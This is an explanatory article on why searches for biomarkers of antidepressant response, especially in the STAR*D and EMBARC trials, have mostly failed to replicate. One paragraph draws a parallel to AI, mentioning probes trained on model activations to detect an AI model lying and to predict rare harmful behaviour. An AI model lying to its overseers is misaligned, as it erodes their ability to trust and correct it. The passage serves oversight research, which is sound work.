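# Failed searches for biomarkers that predict psychiatric treatment response, and what they imply for predicting AI behaviour from internal states

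## What would a marker of treatment response have to do?

A biomarker, or marker for short, is a measured feature of the body or brain that indicates a state or forecasts an outcome. Psychiatrists most want to forecast whether a particular patient will improve on a particular treatment, and researchers have spent more than four decades looking for a marker that can do this. Most of this work concerns major depression, a common illness with many treatments, none of which helps everyone. Researchers have tried recordings of the brain's electrical activity, brain scans, blood tests and genes. Many candidates predicted response better than chance in the study that first proposed them, but almost none guides routine care.

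Psychiatrists would like a test like the one that helps guide breast cancer treatment. A laboratory can check tumour tissue for oestrogen receptors, and a positive result supports treatment with the drug tamoxifen. Schiller (2019), in *Quantitative Electroencephalography in Guiding Treatment of Major Depression*, uses this example to point out that psychiatry has no comparable physiological test.

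### Treatment by trial and error

Without a predictive test, a psychiatrist picks an antidepressant, waits several weeks and, if the patient is no better, changes the dose, switches to another drug or adds a second one. Jaworska, de la Salle and colleagues (2019) describe this as sequential trial and error in *Leveraging Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Antidepressant Treatment Response*, and note that each new attempt may take weeks to evaluate while the patient still has symptoms.

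The largest study of such a sequence is STAR\*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression), a trial funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health. It enrolled 4,041 outpatients at 41 clinics. Everyone began on the antidepressant citalopram. Patients who did not recover, or could not tolerate the drug, could move on to a second, third and fourth step, each lasting about 12 weeks. Rush, Trivedi and colleagues (2006) reported in *Acute and Longer-Term Outcomes in Depressed Outpatients* that 36.8% of patients reached remission, meaning a near-absence of symptoms, in the first step, 30.6% in the second, 13.7% in the third and 13.0% in the fourth. A patient who reached the fourth step could have spent about eight months on treatments that had not worked.

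These figures are disputed. Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023) obtained the patient-level data and recalculated them in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*.

| Treatment step | Remission, Rush and colleagues | Remission, Pigott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36.8% | 25.5% |
| Second | 30.6% | 21.3% |
| Third | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Fourth | 13.0% | 10.4% |
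| All four together | 67% | 35.0% |

The gap is widest in the bottom row. Rush and colleagues estimated that of 100 patients starting on citalopram, 37 would remit at the first step, 19 at the second, 6 at the third and 5 at the fourth. They called the resulting 67% theoretical because it assumes that nobody leaves the study. But Pigott and colleagues counted 34.5% of patients dropping out after the first step, 35.5% after the second and 46.2% after the third. Their reanalysis treated patients without a final interview as unremitted. It also excluded 931 people who lacked a qualifying severity score at the outset, and it replaced the patients' own questionnaire with the interview-based scale that the trial's protocol had named as the primary outcome. Using the questionnaire where interviews were missing raised the total remission rate from 35.0% to 41.3%.

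In their *Psychiatric Times* reply, *Rejecting the Accusation of a Violated STAR\*D Protocol*, the STAR\*D investigators denied breaking the protocol and said the largest source of disagreement was how dropouts were handled. Neither side's assumption about those patients is likely to be right, because some people stop coming when they feel well and others when the drug makes them feel worse. The choice of scale also matters a good deal. *Restoring STAR\*D*, a later preprint from the reanalysis group (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025), looked at patients who added bupropion to citalopram in the second step. On the interview scale, the original investigators reported 29.7% remission and the reanalysis found 25.0%, a difference well within chance. The published rate on the patients' questionnaire was 39.0%.

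The case for a marker is much the same whoever is right, because in both versions most patients had not remitted after the first drug and the remission rate had fallen steeply by the third. This fall does not prove that the later treatments are weaker. Patients reached the fourth step only after three treatments had failed them, and Rush and colleagues found that these patients tended to have a heavier burden of depressive illness and more psychiatric and medical disorders alongside it. The trial also had no placebo group at any stage, and Pigott and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the drugs, how much from placebo effects and how much from the passage of time. The lack of a placebo group also severely weakens much of the research on markers.

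### The measurements and the outcomes

Most candidate brain markers come from electroencephalography (EEG) or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). EEG records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Jaworska and colleagues, for example, used a 32-electrode cap to record each patient for three minutes at rest with eyes closed. They corrected for eye movements, cut the recording into two-second pieces, and calculated how much of the signal's power fell into the delta (1 to 4 cycles per second, or Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 30 Hz) bands. Additional software can roughly estimate which brain regions produced the activity. fMRI measures blood oxygenation as an indirect sign of brain activity. It locates the activity more precisely than EEG does, but it tracks changes more slowly, costs more and requires a scanner.

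A marker's use depends on when it is measured. A recording made before treatment could inform the choice of the first drug. Some EEG markers need a second recording after a week on the drug, so at most they can help clinicians stop an ineffective drug sooner.

Most trials measure the outcome with one of two clinician-rated scales, the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression (HAM-D) or the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). On the 17-item HAM-D that STAR\*D used, a score of 0 to 7 means no depression, 8 to 13 mild, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 25 severe and anything higher very severe. Response usually means a fall of at least half from the starting score. Remission means a score near the healthy range, 7 or below on this scale.

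The two outcomes can differ. A patient whose score falls from 24 to 12 has responded but is still mildly depressed. One whose score falls from 24 to 13 counts as a non-responder, though a different interviewer might have scored that patient one point lower. A marker of response therefore has to predict which side of a researcher-chosen cutoff a patient will fall on, using a score that is continuous and somewhat noisy.

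### Prognostic markers and moderators

Suppose that patients with a high reading on some marker improve more on an antidepressant than patients with a low one. The high group might have improved more whatever they were given, including placebo, in which case the marker is prognostic. Or the drug might do more for the high group than for the low group, which would make the marker a moderator. Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues (2002), in *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, define moderators as identifying on whom, and under what circumstances, treatments have different effects.

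US health agencies use different terms for the same distinction. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) describes a prognostic biomarker as one that reflects characteristics of the patient or the disease that bear on the likely clinical outcome. In the group's entry *Predictive Biomarker*, a predictive biomarker identifies who is more likely to benefit from, or be harmed by, a given exposure. This is the agencies' term for a moderator. It is easy to misread, because researchers also use "predictor of response" for any measurement that correlates with improvement.

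A short equation separates the two cases:

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·M + b3·T·M

Y is the patient's improvement in points on the rating scale. T is the treatment, 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo. M is the marker, 1 for a high reading and 0 for a low one. The constant b0 is the improvement of low-marker patients on placebo, and b1 is what the drug adds for them. The prognostic part is b2, how much more high-marker patients improve than low-marker patients when both take placebo. The moderator part is b3, the drug's benefit for high-marker patients minus its benefit for low-marker patients. A marker can have both parts.

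Take first an invented marker that is purely prognostic.

| Average improvement (points) | Drug | Placebo | Gain from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Low marker | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Here b0 is 7, b1 is 1, b2 is 4 and b3 is 0. The marker predicts improvement quite well, but it doesn't help decide who should take the drug, because the drug adds one point for everyone. A psychiatrist might still use the marker to see low-marker patients more often, and a researcher might use it to balance the two arms of a trial.

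Now change only the placebo column.

| Average improvement (points) | Drug | Placebo | Gain from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Low marker | 8 | 8 | 0 |

This time b0 is 8, b1 is 0, b2 is −1 and b3 is 5. High-marker patients gain five points from the drug and low-marker patients gain nothing, so a psychiatrist who knew a patient's marker level would have good reason to try something else if it was low.

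The drug columns of the two tables are identical, so anyone who gives the drug to every patient and compares high with low readings will find 12 points against 8 in both cases. In the equation, T is then always 1, which leaves Y = (b0 + b1) + (b2 + b3)·M. This design gives only the sum b2 + b3, which is 4 in both tables. Separating b2 from b3 requires a comparison arm, and more patients or better statistics cannot replace it. In EMBARC, a trial of the antidepressant sertraline, researchers randomised patients to drug or placebo, so they could make the comparison.

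Even a genuine moderator may not change the choice of treatment. If drug A beats drug B by five points among high-marker patients and by one point among low-marker patients, b3 is 4, but both groups do better on A. The marker can change a prescription only if the ranking of the two drugs reverses between the groups, or if A's advantage in one group is too small to justify its side effects or cost.

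Moderators are also hard to find because their effects are estimated less precisely. The average effect of a drug is the difference between everyone on the drug and everyone on placebo. A moderator effect is the difference between two such differences, each estimated from half the patients. With four groups of equal size, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is twice that of the average drug effect, so detecting a moderator effect as large as the average drug effect takes four times as many patients.

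Individual changes in STAR\*D's first step had a standard deviation of about 8 HAM-D points. With 200 patients, that spread gives b3 a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. The five-point effect in the table above would be just over the usual threshold of two standard errors, and an effect half that size would usually fall below it. The textbook chapter *Moderators and mediators of intervention effects* gives the same warning about sample size. It adds that most moderator analyses are exploratory, so any moderator they find needs replication.

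Neglected moderators can also make a drug's average effect hard to reproduce. Suppose the second table holds, and that 80% of patients at one clinic have a high reading but only 20% do at another. The first clinic will measure an average drug benefit of four points and the second a benefit of one, even if they use the same drug and their staff are equally careful. *Messages for Clinicians*, a paper on moderators for practising psychiatrists, attributes failures to replicate results across sites partly to a poor understanding of moderators.

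### From a group difference to a forecast for one patient

A difference between group averages, even a reliable one, can leave the two groups overlapping heavily. To judge a marker as a test for individuals, researchers choose a cut-off and count. Sensitivity is the share of true responders whom the test labels as responders. Specificity is the share of true non-responders whom it labels as non-responders. A patient who has just received a result needs a third quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of those with a positive result who really go on to respond. It depends on the base rate p, meaning how common response is in the group that takes the test:

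PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The first term counts true positives and the last counts false positives. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.70 each.

| Base rate | People with the outcome | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 150 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 300 | 210 | 210 | 0.50 |
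| 1% | 10 | 7 | 297 | about 0.02 |

The test is equally good in every row, but the base rate changes how often a positive result is correct. At a base rate of 50%, a positive result is correct 70% of the time. At 30%, roughly the rate of remission on a first antidepressant, it is correct half the time. At 1%, there are about 42 false positives for every true positive, although a positive result still more than doubles the chance of the outcome.

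A test's published predictive values also shift when it is used in a setting with a different remission rate. Schiller, whose affiliations include a vendor of EEG tests, reviews an EEG formula, the Antidepressant Treatment Response index. In a study of 73 patients on the antidepressant escitalopram, 38.4% remitted, and the index predicted remission with 61% sensitivity and 82% specificity, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 68%. Among patients like those in STAR\*D's fourth step, where 13.0% remitted, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 34%. The actual PPV could be lower, because sensitivity and specificity often drop in a new population too.

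None of these quantities separates a moderator from a prognostic marker, because a researcher can compute all of them in patients who took the same drug, with no comparison arm. In the first row of the table, patients with a negative result still have a 30% chance of responding. A psychiatrist would withhold the drug from them only if some other treatment offered better odds, and whether one does depends on b3.

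### Validation and added value

A test usually looks best on the patients whose data were used to build it. Jaworska and colleagues had 51 patients, 27 responders and 24 non-responders. For each patient, they had 280 readings of EEG power at the scalp and 840 estimates for regions inside the brain, counting both recording sessions and all frequency bands. If none of these 1,120 numbers were related to response, about 56 would still separate the two groups at the conventional 5% significance level. A model using all the features their method selected, including clinical ones, reached 88% accuracy, and one using the 12 best features reached 78%. Jaworska and colleagues wrote that the result must be replicated in large independent samples.

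Cross-validation is the usual first safeguard. The researcher divides the data set into, say, ten parts, builds the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test. It works only if the researcher makes every choice that uses the outcome, including which measurements to keep, afresh in each round. A researcher who picks the best measurements using all the patients before cross-validating has already let the test patients influence the model.

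Even a properly run cross-validation tests a model only on patients from the same study. The patients came from the same clinics, the same machine recorded them and the same staff rated their symptoms, and the model's predictions may depend on any of this without its builders noticing. In external validation, researchers fix the model's features, weights and cut-off, then apply it to people from a different study. This is much closer to how a clinic would use it.

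A marker that passes external validation may still add little to a forecast made from information that is easy to collect, such as the patient's age, the severity of the symptoms and any early improvement. The amount it adds is called its incremental validity. To measure it, researchers fit one model on the easily collected information alone and a second with the marker added, then compare the two on new patients. If the first model is right 65% of the time and the second 66%, the marker has added one percentage point of accuracy, however well it predicted on its own. In the escitalopram study, the EEG index predicted response, but so did the change in the HAM-D score over the first week, which Schiller remarks is certainly easier to obtain. Only the EEG index predicted remission.

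People who study AI systems also want to predict behaviour from internal measurements, and they may run into the same obstacles. Current AI models are neural networks, and the numbers a network computes as it processes an input are called its activations. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to detect properties of the model, such as whether it is lying. If probes could also predict what the model does later, developers could act before any harm occurred. Psychiatrists have tried for decades to make this kind of prediction about patients, and their record is evidence of how often a promising first result holds up. The bottom row of the predictive-value table is the most relevant to AI, since the behaviour that worries developers most may be rare.

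## What did the EMBARC trial find?

EMBARC (Establishing Moderators and Biosignatures of Antidepressant Response in Clinical Care) was a US trial in which researchers measured each patient's brain, blood and behaviour, then randomly assigned the patient to the antidepressant sertraline or placebo. *Brain regulation of emotional conflict predicts antidepressant treatment response for depression* (Fonzo, Etkin and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the largest placebo-controlled depression trial to include brain imaging.

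### The design

Four centres recruited patients between July 2011 and December 2015: Columbia University in New York, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Pizzagalli, Webb and colleagues (2018) list the entry rules in *Pretreatment Rostral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Theta Activity in Relation to Symptom Improvement*. Patients were 18 to 65 years old and had first become depressed before the age of 30. Their depression was either chronic, with a current episode of more than two years, or recurrent. The investigators wanted patients who resembled one another. They also excluded anyone who had already taken an antidepressant without success in the current episode, which Fonzo and colleagues say increased the power to detect moderators. The findings may therefore not apply to people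 who first become depressed in middle age or who have already tried several drugs without success.

The first stage lasted eight weeks. Doctors could raise the dose of sertraline from 50 mg to 200 mg a day, and interviewers scored each patient on the 17-item HAM-D at the start and at weeks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers*, a 2025 re-analysis of the trial, describes the second stage. Patients whose global rating at week 8 was worse than "much improved" counted as non-responders. Non-responders on placebo switched to sertraline, and non-responders on sertraline switched to bupropion, an antidepressant with a different mechanism. Responders stayed on their original treatment.

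Chance played no part in this second assignment. Only the first stage, with its randomised placebo group, can therefore separate moderators from prognostic markers.

According to *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, EMBARC's measurements included fMRI at rest and during tasks, scans of the brain's wiring and blood flow, EEG, cognitive and behavioural tests, and blood samples. The EEG sessions recorded resting activity and evoked potentials, which are the brain's brief electrical responses to stimuli such as tones. Staff repeated many of these measurements after one week of treatment to look for early changes. Forty healthy volunteers served as a comparison group. The investigators hoped to eventually combine the results into a single score, the Depression Treatment Response Index, that a psychiatrist could use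 to choose a drug.

Some papers report 309 randomised patients (for example, Fonzo and colleagues) and others report 296 (for example, Pizzagalli and colleagues). *Psychometric Properties of the Concise Associated Symptom Tracking Scale* explains that EMBARC enrolled 309 people with depression, but 10 belonged to a feasibility sample and 3 were found to be ineligible after randomisation. Of the remaining 296, 146 were on sertraline and 150 on placebo. Most analyses include fewer than 296 patients, because nine people left before their first dose and many others had missing or unusable recordings.

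### How much did sertraline help?

Fonzo and colleagues compared 122 patients on sertraline with 129 on placebo. The sertraline group did better by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.52). This is close to the average advantage in large meta-analyses of antidepressants, but the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

The width of that interval implies that EMBARC could reliably detect only large moderator effects. The standard error of the drug's average benefit is about 0.13. If a moderator divides the patients into equal halves, the standard error of the difference in benefit between them is twice as large, about 0.26. The difference would then have to be about half a standard deviation to reach statistical significance, which is nearly double the average benefit. A marker would just qualify if one half gained 0.54 from the drug and the other half gained nothing.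 Models that use the marker as a continuous score and include every visit can do somewhat better.

### Theta activity in the rostral anterior cingulate

The best-supported EMBARC result concerns theta activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex (rACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Since 1997, researchers had linked high rACC activity before treatment to a better outcome. Pizzagalli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 19 of 23 studies found the link. But the largest of those studies had only 44 depressed outpatients, and nearly all the earlier work lacked a placebo group. Nobody had tested whether adding the marker to ordinary clinical information improved predictions.

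Patients had four two-minute EEG recordings, two with their eyes open. The four sites used different EEG machines, so the researchers converted the recordings to a common layout and processed them all in the same way. They then estimated theta activity in a small cluster of brain locations that an earlier study had linked to outcome. Using these locations left them much less room to search for one that happened to fit.

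Of the 296 patients, 248 had usable recordings. Those with higher rACC theta improved more. Patients whose theta was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 1.5 points lower on the HAM-D at week 8. A model using clinical and demographic information explained 31.1% of the variation between patients in their rate of improvement, and adding theta raised this to 39.6%.

The relationship between baseline rACC theta and improvement was similar on sertraline and placebo, as Pizzagalli and colleagues had predicted. They concluded that rACC theta is a prognostic marker and that its use in choosing a treatment appears limited. The evidence that it isn't also a moderator is weaker than the evidence that it predicts improvement. The estimated slope was −1.05, and the estimated difference in slope between the arms was 0.32, with a confidence interval from −1.08 to 1.72, which is wide enough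 to include a difference as large as the slope itself.

The 8.5% also calls for caution because it measures how well the model fits the same patients whose data were used to build it, after a stepwise procedure had selected the predictors. Pizzagalli and colleagues did not test the final model on new patients, and they call the added variance modest. Results from other studies are mixed, and in the larger iSPOT-D trial the theta result was in the opposite direction.

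Two other EMBARC analyses support the prognostic reading. *Neural Predictors of the Antidepressant Placebo Response* reviews a search through 283 variables in 141 patients on placebo. Higher rACC theta was again associated with improvement, as were milder depression, younger age and less neuroticism. *Pretreatment Rostral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Connectivity With Salience Network Predicts Depression Recovery* (Whitton, Webb and colleagues, 2019) examined how theta activity in the rACC varied together with activity in other brain networks, and also found a marker that predicted recovery on either treatment. But these analyses used many of the same patients and the same recordings, so they are not independent replications.

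### Brain activity during emotional conflict

Fonzo and colleagues did report a moderator. Patients in a scanner saw a happy or fearful face with the word "HAPPY" or "FEAR" printed across it, and had to press a key for the emotion on the face while ignoring the word. They responded 58 milliseconds slower on average when the word and the face disagreed. This slowing was about 17 milliseconds smaller if the previous trial had also contained a mismatch, as though the first conflict had prepared them for the second. Psychologists call this adjustment conflict regulation.

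The researchers had chosen two brain measures in advance. The first was the extra activity on mismatched trials. The second, a measure of conflict regulation, was the change in activity when one mismatched trial followed another. The second gave the clearer result: patients with a larger drop in activity gained more from sertraline relative to placebo. This effect appeared in several regions, including the dorsal anterior cingulate and the insula, after a correction for searching the whole brain.

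Fonzo and colleagues trained a regression model on the sertraline patients to predict each person's improvement, using tenfold cross-validation. Predicted and actual improvement correlated at r = 0.49, so the predictions accounted for about 24% of the variation. When they applied the same model to the placebo patients, the correlation was −0.06. A model built on the other brain measure, the response to conflict itself, predicted almost nothing (r = 0.003).

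The result fits the researchers' broad hypothesis that an intact ability to manage emotional conflict helps people benefit from sertraline, but it fits the more detailed theory less well. Earlier work had tied depression to a failure to activate the rostral cingulate during this task. In EMBARC, lower activity there predicted a better outcome on both sertraline and placebo, so it did not identify who would benefit from the drug in particular. *Suppressed activity of the rostral anterior cingulate cortex as a biomarker* reviews earlier findings that also link lower activity to better outcomes, in which patients who cannot suppress this region during demanding tasks tend to respond poorly. The depressed patients also did not differ from healthy volunteers in brain activity during conflict regulation. Fonzo and colleagues suggest that the theory may need revising, though with only 40 volunteers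 they could have missed a difference.

### The SELSER signature

The most striking claim from EMBARC is based on resting EEG, analysed with a machine-learning method called SELSER (Sparse EEG Latent Space Regression). Each scalp electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, so SELSER forms weighted combinations of the electrodes, calculates the power of each combined signal, and uses those powers in a linear equation to predict the change in HAM-D score. It fits the electrode weights and the equation together, with a penalty that keeps the number of combined signals small.

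The developers had good recordings from 228 patients, 109 on sertraline and 119 on placebo. They built eight models for each arm, one for each of four frequency bands with eyes open and with eyes closed. Only one of the sertraline models worked, the one based on alpha activity with eyes open. In cross-validation, its predictions correlated with actual improvement at r = 0.60. When the developers applied it to the placebo patients, the correlation was −0.03.

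The meta-analysis *Predicting treatment response using EEG in major depressive disorder* gives the sertraline figure as an R² of 0.60. The original value is a correlation of 0.60, which explains about 36% of the variation, not 60%.

To illustrate what the signature might do in a clinic, the developers split patients at the middle of the predicted scores and counted responders.

| Predicted benefit from sertraline | Responded on sertraline | Responded on placebo | Difference |
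|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 65% | 35% | +30 points |
| Below the median | 20% | 34% | −14 points |

This is the pattern a useful moderator would produce. But if the bottom row were accurate, sertraline would be worse than placebo for half of these patients. With only 50 to 60 people in each cell, that 14-point deficit could easily be due to chance, and the true gap between the two rows may well be smaller than 44 points.

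In a harder test, the developers trained the model on three sites and predicted outcomes at the fourth. Accuracy varied widely at first because the sites used different EEG equipment. After the developers subtracted each site's average signal pattern, the correlation was 0.45. A clinic using this version would therefore need recordings from a batch of its own patients before it could interpret its first result. The model also did worse with less training data, with a correlation of 0.38 when the developers trained it on half of the patients and tested it on the other half.

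Conventional methods, including ones that used alpha power at each electrode, failed on the same recordings. The developers take this as evidence that SELSER extracts something the older methods miss. It also means the finding depends on one algorithm, so confirming it in new patients is especially important.

### Tests of SELSER outside EMBARC

The developers tested the EMBARC-trained model on three other groups of patients. The first group was 72 people with depression who had reported how well earlier antidepressants had worked for them. The model predicted more improvement for the 51 who had partly responded to a drug than for the 21 for whom at least two drugs had failed. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the patients had taken these drugs before their EEGs were recorded. Years of illness and repeated drug trials could have altered the recordings, so the result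 doesn't show that the model can predict response before treatment.

A second group of 24 patients had both an EEG and the emotional-conflict scan. Their SELSER predictions correlated with the fMRI model's predictions at r = 0.44, which is some evidence that the two methods detect a related trait. But with only 24 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.7, and nobody in this group received a treatment whose outcome could test either prediction.

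The third group was 152 patients who received psychotherapy and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which stimulates the brain with magnetic pulses through the scalp. Patients whom the model predicted would do badly on sertraline improved more with one form of TMS. The developers made eight comparisons, testing two forms of TMS on four symptom measures, and one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, on an anxiety subscale rather than the depression score.

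None of the three groups had an EEG and then started sertraline so that researchers could compare the forecast with the result. The developers acknowledged that their specific predictions still needed replication in an entirely independent sample. One of them, Amit Etkin, said in the US National Institutes of Health summary *Neural signature predicts antidepressant response* that work remained before routine clinical use. Etkin also founded Alto Neuroscience, which Dolan (2020) mentions in *Neuroscience study finds the brain's response to emotional conflict predicts antidepressant treatment*.

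### Other markers from the same patients

*Effect of Intrinsic Patterns of Functional Brain Connectivity* (Chin Fatt, Jha and colleagues, 2020) used resting fMRI from 279 patients to test whether functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, predicted different outcomes on sertraline and placebo. It reported connections that did so both within and between brain networks. For instance, connections involving the hippocampus predicted outcomes on the drug and on placebo in opposite directions. It also reported connections that predicted improvement on either treatment.

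Other teams looked for predictors in EEG connectivity (221 patients), global brain connectivity, and scans from a reward task, which they analysed with deep learning. Researchers could also use the trial's tests to study the loudness dependence of auditory evoked potentials, which is how steeply the brain's response to a tone increases with the tone's volume. Pizzagalli and colleagues listed that measure among the promising moderators in the wider literature but said it needed replication before clinical use.

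New analyses of the trial's data have kept appearing. In *Transient frontal spectral events from EEG predict antidepressant response to sertraline*, Waller, Carpenter and Jones (2026) reanalysed the EEG recordings by counting brief bursts of activity, where earlier work had averaged power over time. Their model predicted the change in patients' depression scores but not whether they crossed the cutoff for response. *A brain-enriched circRNA blood biomarker can predict response to SSRI antidepressants* (2026) linked pretreatment levels of a circular RNA called CDR1as to response on sertraline, but found no such link on placebo or on bupropion after sertraline. A moderator would produce this pattern, but so can chance, when the link passes a significance threshold in one group and falls short in another. A direct test would check whether the relationship differs between the groups.

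*Brain Ventricle and Choroid Plexus Morphology as Predictor of Treatment Response* also examined the shape of the brain's fluid-filled spaces, and *Fibroblast growth factor 21 (FGF21) is increased in MDD* examined a metabolic hormone. The table covers the main analyses whose type of claim is clearest, including two prediction rules that a later trial tested.

| Measure | Patients | Claim | Type | Evidence outside EMBARC |
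|---|---|---|---|---|
| rACC theta (EEG) | 248 | Explains 8.5% of variation beyond clinical information | Prognostic | Many small earlier studies, with mixed results |
| rACC theta connectivity (EEG) | 238 | Predicts recovery on either treatment | Prognostic | None in the original analysis |
| Emotional-conflict fMRI | 251 in the drug comparison | r = 0.49 on sertraline, −0.06 on placebo | Moderator | Applied to 24 people, without treatment outcomes |
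| Resting fMRI connectivity | 279 | Some connections predict opposite outcomes on drug and placebo | Moderator | None in the original analysis |
| SELSER (EEG) | 228 | r = 0.60 on sertraline, −0.03 on placebo | Moderator | Three groups, none newly started on sertraline |
| Combined rules for sertraline and bupropion | 103 | Identify likely responders to each drug | Intended to guide choice | One randomised trial, no gain from matching |

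### What do so many markers from one trial mean?

All of these markers could be real. Depression and its treatment involve the whole brain, so a patient who is likely to benefit from sertraline might differ from other patients in EEG, brain scans and blood. But the markers all come from the same few hundred people. If the sertraline group happened to include some unusual patients who recovered quickly, several measurements could pick out those same patients, and each result would seem to support the others.

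Researchers specified more in advance for some analyses than for others. Pizzagalli and colleagues predicted the region, the direction of the effect and the lack of a difference between arms. Fonzo and colleagues fixed two contrasts and a general hypothesis, then searched the whole brain for where the effect would appear. The SELSER developers expected theta and alpha activity to be most informative, but only alpha was, and only in the eyes-open resting condition. This surprised them because alpha rhythms are stronger with the eyes closed.

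These teams corrected for the comparisons within their own analyses, but not for the other teams' searches. Some of the EMBARC results would still be significant at a much stricter threshold. For example, the p-value for baseline rACC theta was 0.004, which stays under 0.05 even when multiplied by eight. But nobody can calculate a proper correction for the whole trial without knowing how many analyses researchers tried and never published.

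The reported p-value for SELSER's sertraline model is about 3 in 100 billion. A permutation test, which refitted the model to 1,000 random shuffles of the outcomes, gave a p-value below 1 in 1,000. The second figure is safer because predictions from cross-validation are not independent of one another. Neither figure can account for overfitting through choices that researchers made before the final analysis.

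The EMBARC papers also differ on how well easily collected information predicts improvement, which affects any estimate of how much a brain marker adds. Pizzagalli and colleagues' model without theta explained 31.1% of the variation. Fonzo and colleagues modelled improvement in the sertraline patients from symptom scores, demographics, task performance and childhood trauma, and got a correlation of 0.08, or less than 1% of the variation. The SELSER developers got 0.26, or about 7%, from a similar list.

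Much of this gap probably reflects the methods. The 31.1% measures how well a model fit the patients used to build it. That model also included the study site, which mattered because patients at Columbia did noticeably better than those elsewhere. The lower figures come from machine-learning models that the researchers judged by how well they predicted outcomes. A brain marker looks much more useful beside a clinical model that explains 1% than beside one that explains 31%, so a claim that brain data outperform clinical data should be tested against the best available clinical model.

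*Reward Behavior Disengagement, a Neuroeconomic Model-Based Objective Measure of Reward Pathology* developed its measure on a randomly selected two-thirds of EMBARC's depressed patients and kept the remaining third for a later test. That test will not be an external validation, because the remaining patients come from the same trial.

EMBARC's data have also served as an external validation set in *Examining factors related to low performance of predicting remission* (2024), which investigated why predictions of remission perform so poorly.

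### The investigators' case

EMBARC was meant to examine a long list of candidate markers. Earlier markers came from small studies, most without a placebo group, so researchers could not tell which were moderators. EMBARC studied one well-characterised group of patients, with standard procedures at four sites and a randomised comparison. Many researchers had studied rACC theta as a predictor of response to antidepressants, but EMBARC found that it also predicted improvement on placebo, which changed how the marker was interpreted.

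Fonzo and colleagues give similar reasons for searching the whole brain. They could not tell from earlier studies which regions would act as moderators, and reporting the full search reduced the temptation to show only the regions with positive results. They also included patients who dropped out. Based on the results, they believe antidepressants may look weak on average because doctors give them to an unselected group, in which some patients benefit a good deal and others gain nothing over placebo.

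That last argument works only if the moderators replicate in new patients. A modest average benefit could equally come from a drug that helps nearly everyone a little. *A common symptom geometry of mood improvement under sertraline and placebo*, a 2025 re-analysis, also provides some evidence that symptoms improve in a similar pattern on drug and placebo, although the accompanying brain patterns differed between the two arms.

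Among the EMBARC investigators, Pizzagalli and colleagues wrote that combinations of the trial's measures should be tested prospectively, and Fonzo and colleagues called replication essential. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* says that combinations of brain and clinical features might predict antidepressant outcomes modestly but meaningfully.

### A trial of EMBARC's markers in new patients

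Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used EMBARC data to build one rule for identifying likely responders to sertraline and another for bupropion, then tested them prospectively in *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*. The sertraline rule used depression severity, neuroticism, employment, connectivity between the rACC and the nucleus accumbens (a reward region), and a test of how well people ignore distracting information. The bupropion rule used the same connectivity measure and two measures from a reward-learning task.

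In cross-validation within EMBARC, the rules reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.66 for sertraline and 0.86 for bupropion. The AUC is the probability that a rule ranks a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The new trial, SMART-D, enrolled 48 unmedicated people with depression and analysed 47. Each took both tests and was then randomly assigned, double-blind, to sertraline or bupropion. Zhukovsky and colleagues had preregistered their main prediction, that patients whose drug matched a positive marker would do better, but the results did not support it. Of the 26 patients on a matching drug, 16 responded (61.5%), compared with 14 of the 21 on a drug that did not match (66.7%).

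Even this comparison favours the markers. Fourteen patients had positive markers for both drugs, so either drug counted as a match. Seven had neither marker, so either drug counted as a mismatch. Only the remaining 26 patients test whether the markers can choose between the drugs. Subtracting the other two groups from the published totals shows that 6 of the 12 patients who got the drug their marker favoured responded, compared with 11 of the 14 who got the other drug. These numbers are far too small to show that following the markers does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

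Zhukovsky and colleagues put more weight on a second registered prediction, that patients with neither marker would do worst. Symptom scores did fall more slowly in those seven patients (p = 0.029). Three of them responded, compared with 17 of 26 patients with one marker and 10 of 14 with both, but the difference in response rates was not statistically significant. The researchers report a 66.8% boost in response rate, which appears to come from comparing patients with both markers (71.4% responded) to those with neither (42.9%). This is a difference between groups of patients rather than an improvement from choosing a better drug, so if it is real, the markers are prognostic.

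SMART-D was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the main comparison runs from roughly 33 percentage points in favour of the mismatched drug to 22 in favour of the matched one. Its patients were also eight years younger on average than EMBARC's, and far more of them had completed higher education. The bupropion rule was at a further disadvantage because it came from EMBARC's second stage, where patients took bupropion only after sertraline had failed. In SMART-D, patients given bupropion received it as their first drug in the trial.

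## Can EEG recordings predict who will respond?

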